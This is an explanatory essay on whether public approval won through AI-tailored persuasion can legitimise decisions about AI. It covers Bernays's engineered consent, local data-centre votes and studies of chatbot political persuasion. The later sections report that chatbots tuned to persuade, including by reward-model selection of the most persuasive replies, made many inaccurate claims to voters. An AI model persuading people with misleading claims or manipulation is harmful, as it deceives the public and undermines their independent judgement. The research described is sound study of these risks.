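# Engineered consent and AI-tailored persuasion: can approval won by personalised AI messaging make decisions about AI legitimate?

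## What consent means here, and which decisions about AI the public is asked to approve

Engineered consent is public approval produced through planned, research-based persuasion. The phrase comes from Edward Bernays, an American public relations adviser who argued from the 1920s to the 1940s that experts could plan what a public would agree to and then bring the agreement about. For decades, persuaders used newspapers, posters and broadcast advertising, which carried the same message to everybody. AI systems can now hold a separate, persuasive conversation with each voter, at a time when voters and officials are deciding what to do about AI itself. Some of the companies that need the public's approval therefore own very good tools for obtaining it. Democratic theorists have long debated whether engineered approval gives anyone the right to go ahead, and the same question now applies to decisions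 about AI.

In an invented town, a developer wants to build a data centre (a large building full of computers) to run AI systems on land the town owns, and the town's charter requires a vote first. During the campaign, the developer offers residents a chatbot that answers questions about the project and argues for it. Many residents ask it about water, noise and the electricity bill, and some talk to it for half an hour. The town votes yes. What does the result entitle the developer and the council each to do?

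The chatbot runs on a language model, a computer program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to carry on a conversation. Before the resident's first message, the campaign gives the model written instructions to support Yes, use the facts provided and stay polite, along with the information the campaign has on file about that resident.

Part of the answer about the town lies in the wording of the ballot question, because a Yes can authorise very little. In 2026 Boulder City, Nevada, asked its voters whether to allow data centres on a tract of city land where the charter permits only a few uses, including solar farms and a desert tortoise preserve. Boulder City's *Ballot Question 1 Explanation and Digest* explained that a Yes would let the council consider leasing land for data centres but would not require it to approve one. The question applied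 only to that tract. Under similar rules, a Yes in our town would let the developer ask for a lease and the council grant or refuse it, but would not give anyone a right to build.

The other part of the answer is harder because it concerns how the developer won the Yes vote. Residents who voted No will also live beside the building, and they may reasonably want a better reason to accept it than that the developer's software was effective at persuading their neighbours.

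### The terms

Consent, in its everyday sense, is permission. A homeowner who signs a form letting the developer run a cable under her garden has consented to the cable, and the developer may now dig where digging would otherwise be trespass. (She has not consented to a substation.)

Consent of the governed extends that idea from one person to a whole population, holding that authority over people is rightful only if they have in some sense agreed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) gives the classic version, from the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who held that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting, expressly or tacitly. A town's residents give something like this consent when they accept a charter under which the majority decides about town land. The qualifier "in some sense" is needed because a resident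 who voted against the data centre agreed, at most, to the way of deciding.

Legitimacy is the right to make and enforce a decision. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the right exists. If No won the vote but the clerk miscounted and nobody ever found out, the whole town would wrongly believe that the council had a right to lease the land. The German sociologist Max Weber used the word "legitimacy" for the belief alone. That definition is useful for explaining why people obey, but it doesn't work here because persuasion campaigns produce beliefs. If legitimacy were only belief, a good enough campaign would always create it.

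Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving honest reasons and evidence that the person can assess. The developer's chatbot does this if a resident changes her vote because it told her accurately how much water the cooling system would draw and showed her where the figure comes from. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The chatbot manipulates a resident if it gets him to say he fears his daughter will leave town for work, and then keeps returning to that fear even though the finished building would employ hardly anyone.

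Those two cases are easy to classify, but many others are not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, draws a working distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion. Manipulation is influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". Rational persuasion is influencing someone with honest and rational arguments, so that they authentically endorse the new belief. According to the report, researchers disagree about where harmful manipulation ends and legitimate influence begins.

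Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three rough families, in which manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people, or pressures them, and some philosophers doubt that any single definition is possible. Each family has trouble with ordinary cases. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine hypnosis or subliminal advertising does, then almost nothing counts. If it has to be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, since the target will almost certainly notice them, yet most people would call them manipulative. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power and calls distinguishing it from persuasion and coercion important and difficult.

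The working distinction also has trouble with arguments that are true but one-sided. Suppose the chatbot in the invented town announces that it works for the developer. It makes only true claims, but picks all of them from the Yes side. The resident probably doesn't fully understand how it is influencing her. But few voters fully understand how a leaflet influences them either, and a strict reading of "full awareness" would condemn most of the campaigning that democracies have always allowed. The encyclopedia raises the same worry about accurate information, where any manipulation lies in the selection.

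Personalisation, or tailoring, means fitting a message to what the sender knows about one recipient, such as age, politics, personality or stated views. A chatbot that talks to a pensioner about property tax and to a young father about the school budget is tailoring its message. Tailoring can be used for rational persuasion, as when a good doctor explains the same operation differently to different patients, but it can also be used for manipulation, so we cannot tell which of the two a message was just from knowing that it was personalised.

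### Three kinds of decision about AI

Here, an AI deployment decision means a public decision to release an AI system, use one in government or services, or build the infrastructure AI needs. The public is much more involved in some of these decisions than in others.

The public has almost no direct say over the release of AI models. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to show powerful new models to the government before releasing them (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* on the legal site Lawfare, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and in October still could not tell which models it covered. The Protect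 Democracy Project, a nonprofit group, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration, but in November the administration declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It is hard to see how people could consent to terms the government will not show them, except in the thin sense of having taken part in the election that chose the government.

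The second kind of decision is whether to use AI in public services, such as to screen claims at a welfare office or to run a chatbot on a city's housing line. Officials often treat these decisions as purchases within a budget. The people most affected are those who depend on the service, and they may be a small share of the electorate. Even a fair citywide vote could therefore approve a system over the objections of nearly everyone who has to deal with it.

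The public votes on AI infrastructure, mostly for legal reasons. A data centre needs land, zoning, power and often a tax arrangement, and in many American towns residents can force a vote on at least one of these. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five such local measures in April, including Boulder City's. Monterey Park, California, had a measure to prohibit data centres in its land-use plan, and voters in Augusta Township, Michigan, were to decide whether to uphold the rezoning of farmland. In Wisconsin, a Janesville measure would require a vote before the city could sell or develop an old factory site for a project costing more than $450 million, and Port Washington voted by 2,710 to 1,371 to require voters' approval for large tax districts. None of the five descriptions mentions AI, and the two from Wisconsin don't mention data centres either.

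### Four kinds of approval

When a developer or a government says "the public approved", it could mean any of several things, some of which carry more authority than others.

A binding vote is the most consequential form of public approval because it changes what the law allows, and it can be hard to undo. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, and the AI company OpenAI announced their support for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI, which would have required age checks and independent safety audits. It would have been a rare public vote on rules for AI systems themselves. Had it reached the ballot and passed, any later change would have needed two-thirds of the legislature, and LAist quoted a critic who feared that this would block stronger rules as the technology changed. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez,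 2026) calls the ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, since every voter is registered and nobody can produce 20,000 of them overnight. But a ballot offers only yes or no, which Sanchez also notes is a poor way to settle noise limits or water sources.

Some votes look binding but are only advisory. In November 2026, Joliet, Illinois, held an advisory referendum on whether the city council should approve data centres for AI. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) cites a report that nearly 80% voted no. The council can legally ignore the result, though that would be unwise.

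Electing representatives gives them a much broader but vaguer authority. Councillors and presidents can decide about AI because they won office, whether or not AI came up in the campaign. In Palm Beach County, Florida, the elected commissioners rejected a data centre by five votes to one after a meeting of more than 12 hours, with no referendum. It is hard to tell from such an election whether voters wanted any particular decision, since each voter gets one choice of candidate to cover schools, taxes, policing and everything else.

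Consultation comments and petitions work differently. Comments are supposed to inform officials. A tip sheet on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, tells commenters that "the comment process is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters. In practice, volume may still count. A Los Angeles Times investigation carried by Government Technology found that an AI-powered advocacy platform had generated more than 20,000 comments against a plan by Southern California's air regulator to phase out gas appliances. The regulator scrapped the plan, and the comments may have helped to sway it. If comments are not votes, those 20,000 should have carried no more weight than the best argument among them.

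A petition, by contrast, can have legal force, but usually it can only require that a question be put to someone else. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) summarises an Ohio Supreme Court ruling under which enough valid signatures oblige the city of Trenton to call a special election on the ban, but do not enact it. A petition's force also depends on local law. Ballotpedia records that a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that a tax incentive for a data centre was not open to referendum. In Mason, Michigan, petitioners gathered 700 signatures against a data-centre ordinance that they thought inadequate, and the council repealed the ordinance rather than hold the vote. The mayor said the council could simply pass it again at its next meeting.

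Opinion polls are evidence of what people think, but they carry no authority of their own, and their results shift with the wording. Mills (2026) relates in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that, after the November 2026 elections, a Republican pollster reported that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. In a nationwide poll that Miller cites, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor. These results can both be true, since very few people may put AI first while a great many give it some weight. This is one reason a company should not be able to cite a poll as permission.

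### A vote on a building

In the invented town, the Yes vote was binding, but it covered only infrastructure. The residents allowed a data centre on a piece of land. They did not decide which AI systems will run there, whether those systems are safe to release, or whether the county should use them to screen welfare claims. They may not even know who the tenant is. In the Palm Beach case, Sanchez notes that by October, three months after the commissioners turned the building down, the public had still not learned who would have used it.

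The same limit applies to a No vote. Even when people vote against a data centre because they dislike AI, they legally decide only what may be built on that land. Voters took the side opposing development in all but one of the 41 local contests in November 2026, and some of that opposition may have been a verdict on AI. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, thinks broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, although he also takes their worries about water and electricity bills seriously. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, was wary of reading the opposition as a national mandate, because other parts of the country want the investment.

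## How Bernays set out to engineer consent

Edward Bernays started out as a theatrical publicist. He was born in Vienna in 1891, a nephew of Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, and grew up in New York. In 1913, while working on two medical magazines, he wanted to help stage *Damaged Goods*, a play that was hard to produce at the time because it argued for sex education. Bernays formed a committee of eminent people to sponsor it and sold four-dollar memberships that included a ticket, which presented the risky play to the public as a respectable cause. Cutlip (1994), in *The Unseen Power*, a history of American public relations, suggests that this may have been the first use of the third-party technique, in which someone the public trusts more than the client makes the recommendation. In 1918 Bernays joined the Committee on Public Information, the government's wartime propaganda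 agency. He later told Cutlip that its methods would work just as easily for organisations in peacetime.

### Why people want what they want

Bernays (1928) wrote in *Propaganda* that "men are rarely aware of the real reasons which motivate their actions." His example is a man who believes he bought a car because he compared the models and picked the best one. According to Bernays, the man is almost certainly fooling himself, and he bought it because a friend who is clever with money had just bought one, or because the neighbours thought he couldn't afford it. He might even prefer to walk, and want the car as proof that he has done well. Bernays credited Freud's followers with the idea that people often want a thing as a substitute for a desire they have had to suppress. A persuader who believes people's stated reasons will therefore appeal to the wrong motives.

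If people can attach a desire to a car, a publicist can try to attach it to something else. An old-fashioned piano salesman tells people to buy a piano because it is cheap and will last for years. Bernays would instead hold an exhibition of music rooms by well-known decorators, invite a famous violinist and a society leader to the opening, and persuade architects to include music rooms in their plans. A family with a music room will sooner or later think of buying a piano, and Bernays wrote that the thought will come to the buyer "as his own idea".

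Much of this owes less to Freud than the family connection suggests. Bernays also drew on Gustave Le Bon and Wilfred Trotter, who wrote that crowds act on impulse and habit and tend to follow a trusted leader. To sell bacon, he would get doctors to say publicly that it is wholesome. This approach relies on the customer's trust in her doctor rather than on a buried longing for bacon. *Manipulating Public Opinion* (Bernays, 1928), an article for sociologists, describes the same approach to selling trimmed hats, with fashion editors, artists and society women in place of doctors.

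Bernays's evidence for these claims was his own stories about his clients. Ten days after the hat show, by his account, the millinery industry "was humming". He admitted that propaganda could never be an exact science and that its results had a wide margin of error. His claim about hidden motives is also hard to test, because a buyer who gives sensible reasons for his choice counts as having fooled himself.

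Bernays thought that politicians were behind the times. He quoted Emily Newell Blair, who calculated that her five-day speaking tour with a senator had reached 1,105 voters who might conceivably have changed their minds, at $15.27 each. She thought no company would tolerate that cost. Bernays's own example is a candidate who wants lower tariffs. If the candidate goes on the radio and explains that tariffs raise prices, he is addressing people who are thinking about other things. Bernays would first have him stage exhibitions in twenty cities showing how much the tariff adds to the price of ordinary goods, and get prominent men to wear cotton suits to important functions until the duty on wool came down. By the time the candidate speaks, the public is already asking the question he wants to answer. Even if everything he tells them about prices is true, his listeners don't know that he arranged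 the events that made them curious.

### The method of 1947

Nearly twenty years later Bernays, in *The Engineering of Consent*, described the job as "getting people to support ideas and programs" using thorough knowledge of the situation, scientific principles and tried practices. Most of the essay is about research and planning, and Bernays recommends reference books such as the World Almanac and the telephone book. He mentions subconscious motives only twice, in passing. The Freudian talk of hidden desires that people associate with the phrase "engineering of consent" comes from his work of the 1920s.

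The consent engineer begins by adding up the available people, money and time, and by learning the subject thoroughly. The next step is to choose objectives, which may be to strengthen the opinions of people who already agree, get those people to act, convert people who disagree, or disrupt the opposition's views. These are very different jobs. In the invented town, a developer whose supporters are a minority of residents could win a low-turnout vote by mobilising them to go to the polls, without converting anybody. Bernays wanted goals stated exactly, as a Red Cross drive sets a sum and a deadline.

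The next step is research on the public, which may show that the original goal was unrealistic. Bernays recommended using questionnaires, interviews and polls to find out what people already know, what they would be willing to do, and whether they get their ideas from bartenders, letter carriers, the comic strip *Little Orphan Annie* or the editorial page of the New York Times. He also recommended visiting the heads of unions, churches, women's clubs and professional associations, both to learn what they thought and to find out whether they would campaign for him.

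The engineer uses the findings to choose themes, which run through the whole campaign and must appeal to the public's motives. The engineer then plans a strategy, which may be a quick push before an election or years of steady work, such as the effort to reduce deaths from tuberculosis. The last step before anyone outside the campaign hears its message is to organise the staff, budget and specialists.

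Bernays turns to tactics only at this point. Timing matters a great deal, because an event delayed by a day can fail. The wording has to suit the audience, with simple language and sixteen-word sentences for the average reader and more difficult copy for people with seventeen years of schooling. Above all, the engineer must create news. A well-planned event breaks the routine and reaches far more people through the press than could attend, and it may prompt group leaders to hold events of their own. Bernays tailored his messages only by group, since he could prepare one appeal for barbers and another for doctors but had no means of preparing one for each barber.

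### Three campaigns

On Easter Sunday 1929, a handful of young women smoked cigarettes in the Fifth Avenue parade in New York. Bernays was working for the American Tobacco Company, and his secretary, Bertha Hunt, had sent telegrams inviting thirty debutantes to take part. She also acted as the group's spokeswoman. The women called their cigarettes "torches of freedom", lit in protest against the taboo on women smoking in the street. For all but one of the marchers, it is unclear what they knew about the tobacco client or whether anyone paid them. Newspaper readers got a story about equal rights. Only a year earlier, Bernays had written that publicists should always tell editors clearly where the news they offer comes from.

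The march became a textbook example of a publicity triumph, largely on Bernays's word. Murphree (2015), in *Edward Bernays's 1929 "Torches of Freedom" march*, concluded that the staging was real but that the press's supposed surrender to it is a myth Bernays spread. Murphree explains in *Teaching the Article* that the study covered more than 250 newspaper articles, including clippings from Bernays's own scrapbooks, many of them the same wire stories in different papers. Coverage was wide but much less admiring than Bernays claimed, and some editors recognised a publicity stunt. The New York World reported that the other paraders ignored the smokers. Women had also been smoking in public for years, and theatres had been opening smoking rooms for them since at least 1920. Press clippings can't show how many women took up smoking because of the march, but they undermine the story that it caused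 a national sensation, which was the main reason to believe it had a large effect.

Light's Golden Jubilee, held on 21 October of the same year, marked the fiftieth anniversary of Thomas Edison's electric lamp. It is closer to the data centre case because the industry behind it needed public goodwill for a technology and for its own control of that technology. *Light's Golden Jubilee* (Bolster, 1929) attributes the name to the National Electric Light Association, the trade body of the private power companies. The electrical industry employed Bernays to handle publicity, and the carmaker Henry Ford hosted the event in Dearborn, Michigan. *Light's Golden Jubilee*, an account by the museum The Henry Ford, records nearly 500 guests at the banquet, including President Hoover, and a radio address by Albert Einstein from Germany. Edison re-enacted the first lighting of his lamp, and listeners across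 the country, who had turned off their lights beforehand, switched them back on when it lit.

The press knew that Bernays was involved. Time's *Bernays Flayed* reports that the trade magazine Editor & Publisher attacked him over a handout to New York newspapers that mentioned the president. People at home in the dark heard a tribute to a popular inventor, and few of them can have connected it with the argument the association had spent the decade trying to win, over whether cities or private companies should own the power supply.

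That wider campaign was far less innocent than the party. Nye's *Public Relations as Covert Political Communication* draws on a federal investigation that ran from 1928 to 1934. A news agency that the association supported sent articles to papers whose editors often didn't know where they came from, and its publicity men wrote letters to the editor for prominent citizens to sign. In 1926 it sent every member of Congress a pamphlet by a professor who claimed that public power in Ontario was no cheaper for farmers, though Ontario's farmers paid about 40% of what American farmers did. Local utilities spent more than $25 million on publicity and advertising in 1927 alone.

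Nye doesn't connect Bernays with any of this, and it would be unfair to blame him for it. It is also unclear what the industry's spending achieved. By 1978 private plants had more than five times the generating capacity of public ones, as we would expect if the campaign had worked. But private companies had supplied most American cities from early on, and they had respectable arguments, such as the danger that politicians would give their friends jobs at a public utility. It is impossible to tell how much the Jubilee itself contributed.

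The third campaign concerned Guatemala, where the United Fruit Company, an American firm that employed Bernays from the 1940s, had huge banana plantations. In 1952 the elected government of Jacobo Árbenz passed a land reform and used it to take over uncultivated land, including much of the company's. Bernays worked to persuade Americans that communism was gaining ground in Guatemala, and arranged for editors and reporters to tour the country as the company's guests. The reporters knew who their host was, but their readers would know only if the newspaper disclosed it. Thomas McCann, who worked in United Fruit's publicity department, wrote in *An American Company* (1976) that the company carefully controlled what the visitors saw and that the press was very willing to go along.

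In June 1954 a small force organised by the CIA invaded Guatemala, and Árbenz resigned. The historian Piero Gleijeses concluded in *Shattered Hope* (1991) that American officials acted mainly because they feared communism, and that they would have feared it without the banana company's help. That conclusion is at odds with some popular accounts, which come close to crediting Bernays with the coup. The American public never voted on the policy. Bernays probably made it easier to defend at home, but how much easier is guesswork.

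### The defence

Bernays thought his work was democratic. In the 1947 essay he argued that free speech and a free press had come to include a right of persuasion, and that engineering consent is "the very essence of the democratic process". Voters expect elected officials to campaign for their own measures, and the alternative is a government that gives orders. The argument is serious, because a rule against organised persuasion would silence unions, churches and charities along with tobacco companies.

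The argument is strongest for unpopular causes. Bernays held that majority opinions are mostly old ones, so a new idea needs organised help to get a hearing. According to the Museum of Public Relations, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, asked him in 1920 to handle publicity for its conference in Atlanta. Bernays later explained that a challenge to southern racial customs would carry more weight coming from the South, so the organisers had black and white southerners make the same case from one platform. Most readers today will approve of that planning.

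Bernays also argued that engineering consent was necessary because leaders facing a crisis often cannot wait for the whole public to understand the facts, particularly when the average adult had only six years of schooling. (His figure was too low; the 1940 census found a median of 8.6 years among adults aged 25 and over.) But he wrote that these leaders still had a duty to bring about as full an understanding as possible, and that engineering consent must under no circumstances displace education. He thought consent engineers would always be needed, since even a perfectly educated public would have blind spots.

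Bernays also set limits on the profession. A public relations adviser should refuse dishonest clients and antisocial causes, and should not "fool or hoodwink the public". But the adviser decides what counts as antisocial, and is paid by one of the parties. Bernays partly recognised this problem. In *Propaganda*, he wrote that the judge and jury hold the deciding power in court, but in public opinion the public relations adviser "is judge and jury". In 1947 he conceded that people who don't deserve goodwill can win it and keep it long enough to do a lot of damage. In the 1928 article, he responded to the danger of tyranny by arguing that a public which learns to ask for what it wants also learns to protect itself from the people who taught it, but it is hard to see how people would learn that from a campaign they never noticed.

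Bernays's idea of consent is a deeper problem. In the 1928 article he called manipulation "a species of education" because it leaves the public free to approve or reject what it is offered. But in *Propaganda*, published the same year, he wrote that it was possible, within limits, to control the masses "without their knowing it". He wanted democracy run by an "intelligent minority", and claimed that society had already agreed to this by letting leaders and propaganda narrow its choices. This stretches John Locke's idea of tacit consent a long way. People who read newspapers and vote for party candidates have not obviously agreed to be steered by somebody they have never heard of. Ernest Gruening, later a US senator, had raised the objection in a 1924 review of Bernays's first book. He asked "Is seduction preferable to ravishment?" and wrote that business, which used to say the public be damned,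 now preferred to fool the public.

### Lippmann and Dewey

The journalist Walter Lippmann had described the same practices in *Public Opinion* (1922), a year before that first book. He argued that modern life is too big and complicated for citizens to know most of it at first hand, so they act on pictures in their heads, which they simplify with ready-made images he called stereotypes. Anyone who controls which facts reach the public can therefore produce agreement, and he called this the "manufacture of consent".

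Bernays quoted Lippmann at length, as if the two were allies. Jansen (2013), in *Semantic Tyranny*, compared their books passage by passage and found that Bernays had turned Lippmann's criticism into an advertisement. Bernays quotes Lippmann's explanation of why organisations hire press agents but leaves out what follows, in which Lippmann calls the press agent "censor and propagandist, responsible only to his employers". Another quotation is made up. Bernays also recommended stereotypes as tools, although Lippmann regarded them as blind spots.

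Some later writers have nevertheless treated the two men as partners. Ewen, in *Excerpts from PR! A Social History of Spin*, pairs Bernays's line about the essence of democracy with Lippmann's remark that whoever masters the current symbols masters the situation. The texts support Jansen, since Lippmann was describing a danger. But Lippmann did doubt that citizens could form sound opinions about distant events, and he wanted research bodies to supply reliable facts to government, business and the press. His experts would help officials reach a decision, whereas Bernays's would get the public to accept a decision already made.

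The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis, but not the idea that experts could make up for an uninformed public. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he compared government to shoemaking, where the shoemaker knows best how to mend a shoe but only the wearer knows that it pinches, and where. He argued that experts who lose touch with the public become a class with interests of its own. Experts should therefore find out the facts, make them public, and leave people to judge what the facts mean for them.

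Dewey also argued that counting votes matters less than how a majority forms. In his view, it mattered whether there was real debate beforehand and whether the larger side changed its views at all to meet the smaller side's objections. The tariff candidate's exhibitions might pass that test if his opponents could get the same attention for their answer. The cigarette march would fail because the company hid its involvement, so nobody could argue with it. Dewey thought the public most needed better methods of discussion and persuasion. He never worked out in any detail how a nation of more than a hundred million people would get them, and he put much of his hope in neighbours talking face to face.

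## How a conversation with a chatbot changes a political opinion

Most of the evidence that Bernays's campaigns worked came from Bernays. Researchers can now measure persuasion much better by having thousands of people talk to a chatbot and comparing them with people who didn't.

### The standard experiment

Suppose researchers want to know how well a chatbot can argue for a data centre. They ask a participant, usually someone paid to answer online surveys, how far she agrees, from 0 to 100, that the town should lease the land. She then exchanges messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for the lease, and answers the question again. A control group, picked at random, answers the same questions but has no persuasive conversation. If the chatbot group finishes at an average of 60 and the control group at 50, the effect is ten percentage points.

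The control group is necessary because people's answers change even when nobody tries to persuade them. Someone who first answers 100, the top of the scale, can only repeat that answer or give a lower one, and without a control group we might attribute the drop to the chatbot.

An effect of ten points may mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. It doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. A resident whose support for the data centre rises from 20 to 30 will probably still vote No.

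*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments. They tested 19 language models on British adults across 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

The paper reports 76,977 participants across three experiments. Many people took part in more than one experiment, so the sample contains 42,357 different people, counted by their accounts on the recruitment site. They had more than 91,000 persuasive conversations in total, since the first experiment included a second conversation.

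### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Chatbots persuade people more in conversation than through a single written message. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 3.6 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But their study was smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points, so the GPT-4.5 result is probably the better guide.

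Bigger models are also more persuasive, but post-training, the further training that a company gives a model after the initial stage, can matter more than size. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, its persuasive effect rose by about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundred times as much computing power. The difference came from post-training, but the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed.

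However, they could do their own post-training, and their most successful method used a second model, called a reward model, to choose the chatbot's replies. They trained it on 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone and they knew how far that person's opinion had moved. The reward model reads a conversation up to a given point and predicts how persuasive the whole conversation will be. In a new conversation, the chatbot writes at least 12 possible replies to each message (20 in the last experiment), and the participant sees only the one that the reward model scores highest.

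This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models, which anyone can download and modify. The effect of the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because each model's replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

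A campaign in one small town would struggle to collect 56,000 conversations, but a company seeking permission in hundreds of towns might manage it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research, does not share transcripts of such conversations with outsiders, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

### Facts work better than stories

The researchers also gave each chatbot one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to present facts and evidence, to tell stories, to point out that similar people already agreed, to appeal to the participant's moral values, and to borrow techniques from debates in Parliament. Another was to use deep canvassing, a method from doorstep campaigning in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. The last described all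 of these methods and let the model choose.

Telling the chatbot to use facts worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction, which gave no method. The second-best instruction beat the plain one by only 1.4 points. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. Their poor results may come more from the chatbot than from the methods, since people may find it hard to believe that a chatbot sympathises with them.

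To find out why facts worked, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, such as "The cooling system will use 200,000 gallons a day." Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

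The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion is fairly strong, but the estimate is imprecise. It was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the data are compatible with values from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so the instruction to use facts could have helped in some other way, for instance by making the chatbot sound more serious.

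Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports about 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 experiments. Both used the same persuasion instruction and had some issues in common. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but nobody ran the old and new models side by side.

Personal information added much less. The researchers tried three ways of using it. In the first, the chatbot saw the participant's starting score and written reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on conversations that also included nine facts about each person, such as age, party and trust in AI. In the third, the reward model used all of this information to pick replies. Taken together, these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and none added more than one point. A chatbot can respond to whatever a participant types even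 without being given personal information, so these figures measure only what that information adds. Studies designed to test tailoring have reached mixed results.

### More claims, less accuracy

The researchers then used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

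Accuracy tended to fall when the researchers tried to make the models more persuasive. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. That version was more persuasive than the one from August 2024 and about 13 percentage points less accurate. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points.

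The researchers also estimated the effect of a campaign using the best model, instruction, training and personal information together. It was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, and 30% were inaccurate, nearly double the usual share. At that rate, a resident who talked to such a chatbot about the data centre would read six or seven inaccurate claims.

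The persuasion does not seem to come from the false claims. In one test, a large Llama model told to make things up made slightly more false claims, but it was no more persuasive than when it was asked for real facts. David Rand, a co-author, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Models probably make false claims because, when asked for 25 facts, they run out of good ones and keep going.

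If so, the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy can be avoided. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations made them about five points more accurate without making them less persuasive. But a campaign that tests only whether its chatbot changes people's minds has no reason to notice when the chatbot becomes less accurate.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

Participants in those experiments mostly discussed issues they would not be voting on. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar tests during real campaigns. They randomly assigned each voter a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates, and their main results measure the gap between the two groups afterwards. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots persuading voters in opposite directions, so these results are not directly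 comparable with Hackenburg's.

| Vote | Participants | Gap between the two groups, in points | Gap without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Massachusetts psychedelics measure, 2024 | 193 without strong views | 22.7 | not tested |

In the United States, the chatbots worked in both directions. The one supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025), and the one supporting Donald Trump moved Harris supporters just over two points towards him (Smithsonian Magazine). These shifts are small on a 100-point scale, but Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The participants also knew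 that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas people who watched Bernays's cigarette march had no such warning.

The Canadian and Polish experiments took place in the last week or two before the vote, as Science in Poland reports. Their effects were much larger than in the United States, where people had probably made up their minds about Trump years earlier. In both countries, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots not to use facts or evidence, and most of the effect disappeared. This is better evidence that facts matter than the correlation with information density, because the researchers controlled whether the chatbots used facts. It isn't perfect, because a chatbot that has to avoid evidence may also argue awkwardly.

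The Massachusetts experiment is the closest to a vote on a data centre. The state was deciding whether to legalise and regulate some psychedelic drugs, a question that involved no candidate and that presumably few people had thought much about. Among voters without strong views, those who heard the case for Yes ended up almost 23 points more favourable to the measure than those who heard the case for No. Strong opponents who talked to the chatbot also ended up about 15 points more favourable than a control group, and strong supporters about six points less favourable. There were only 99 strong opponents, so their true shift could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

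An AI fact-checker scored the pro-Trump chatbot's statements about 22 points lower for accuracy, out of 100, than the pro-Harris chatbot's. The gap appeared again when the researchers had 12 other models write opening replies for the same voters. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots supporting the more right-wing candidate were also less accurate, but by much smaller margins. Vargiu and Nai suggest that campaigns can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge, even when the models are instructed to be truthful.

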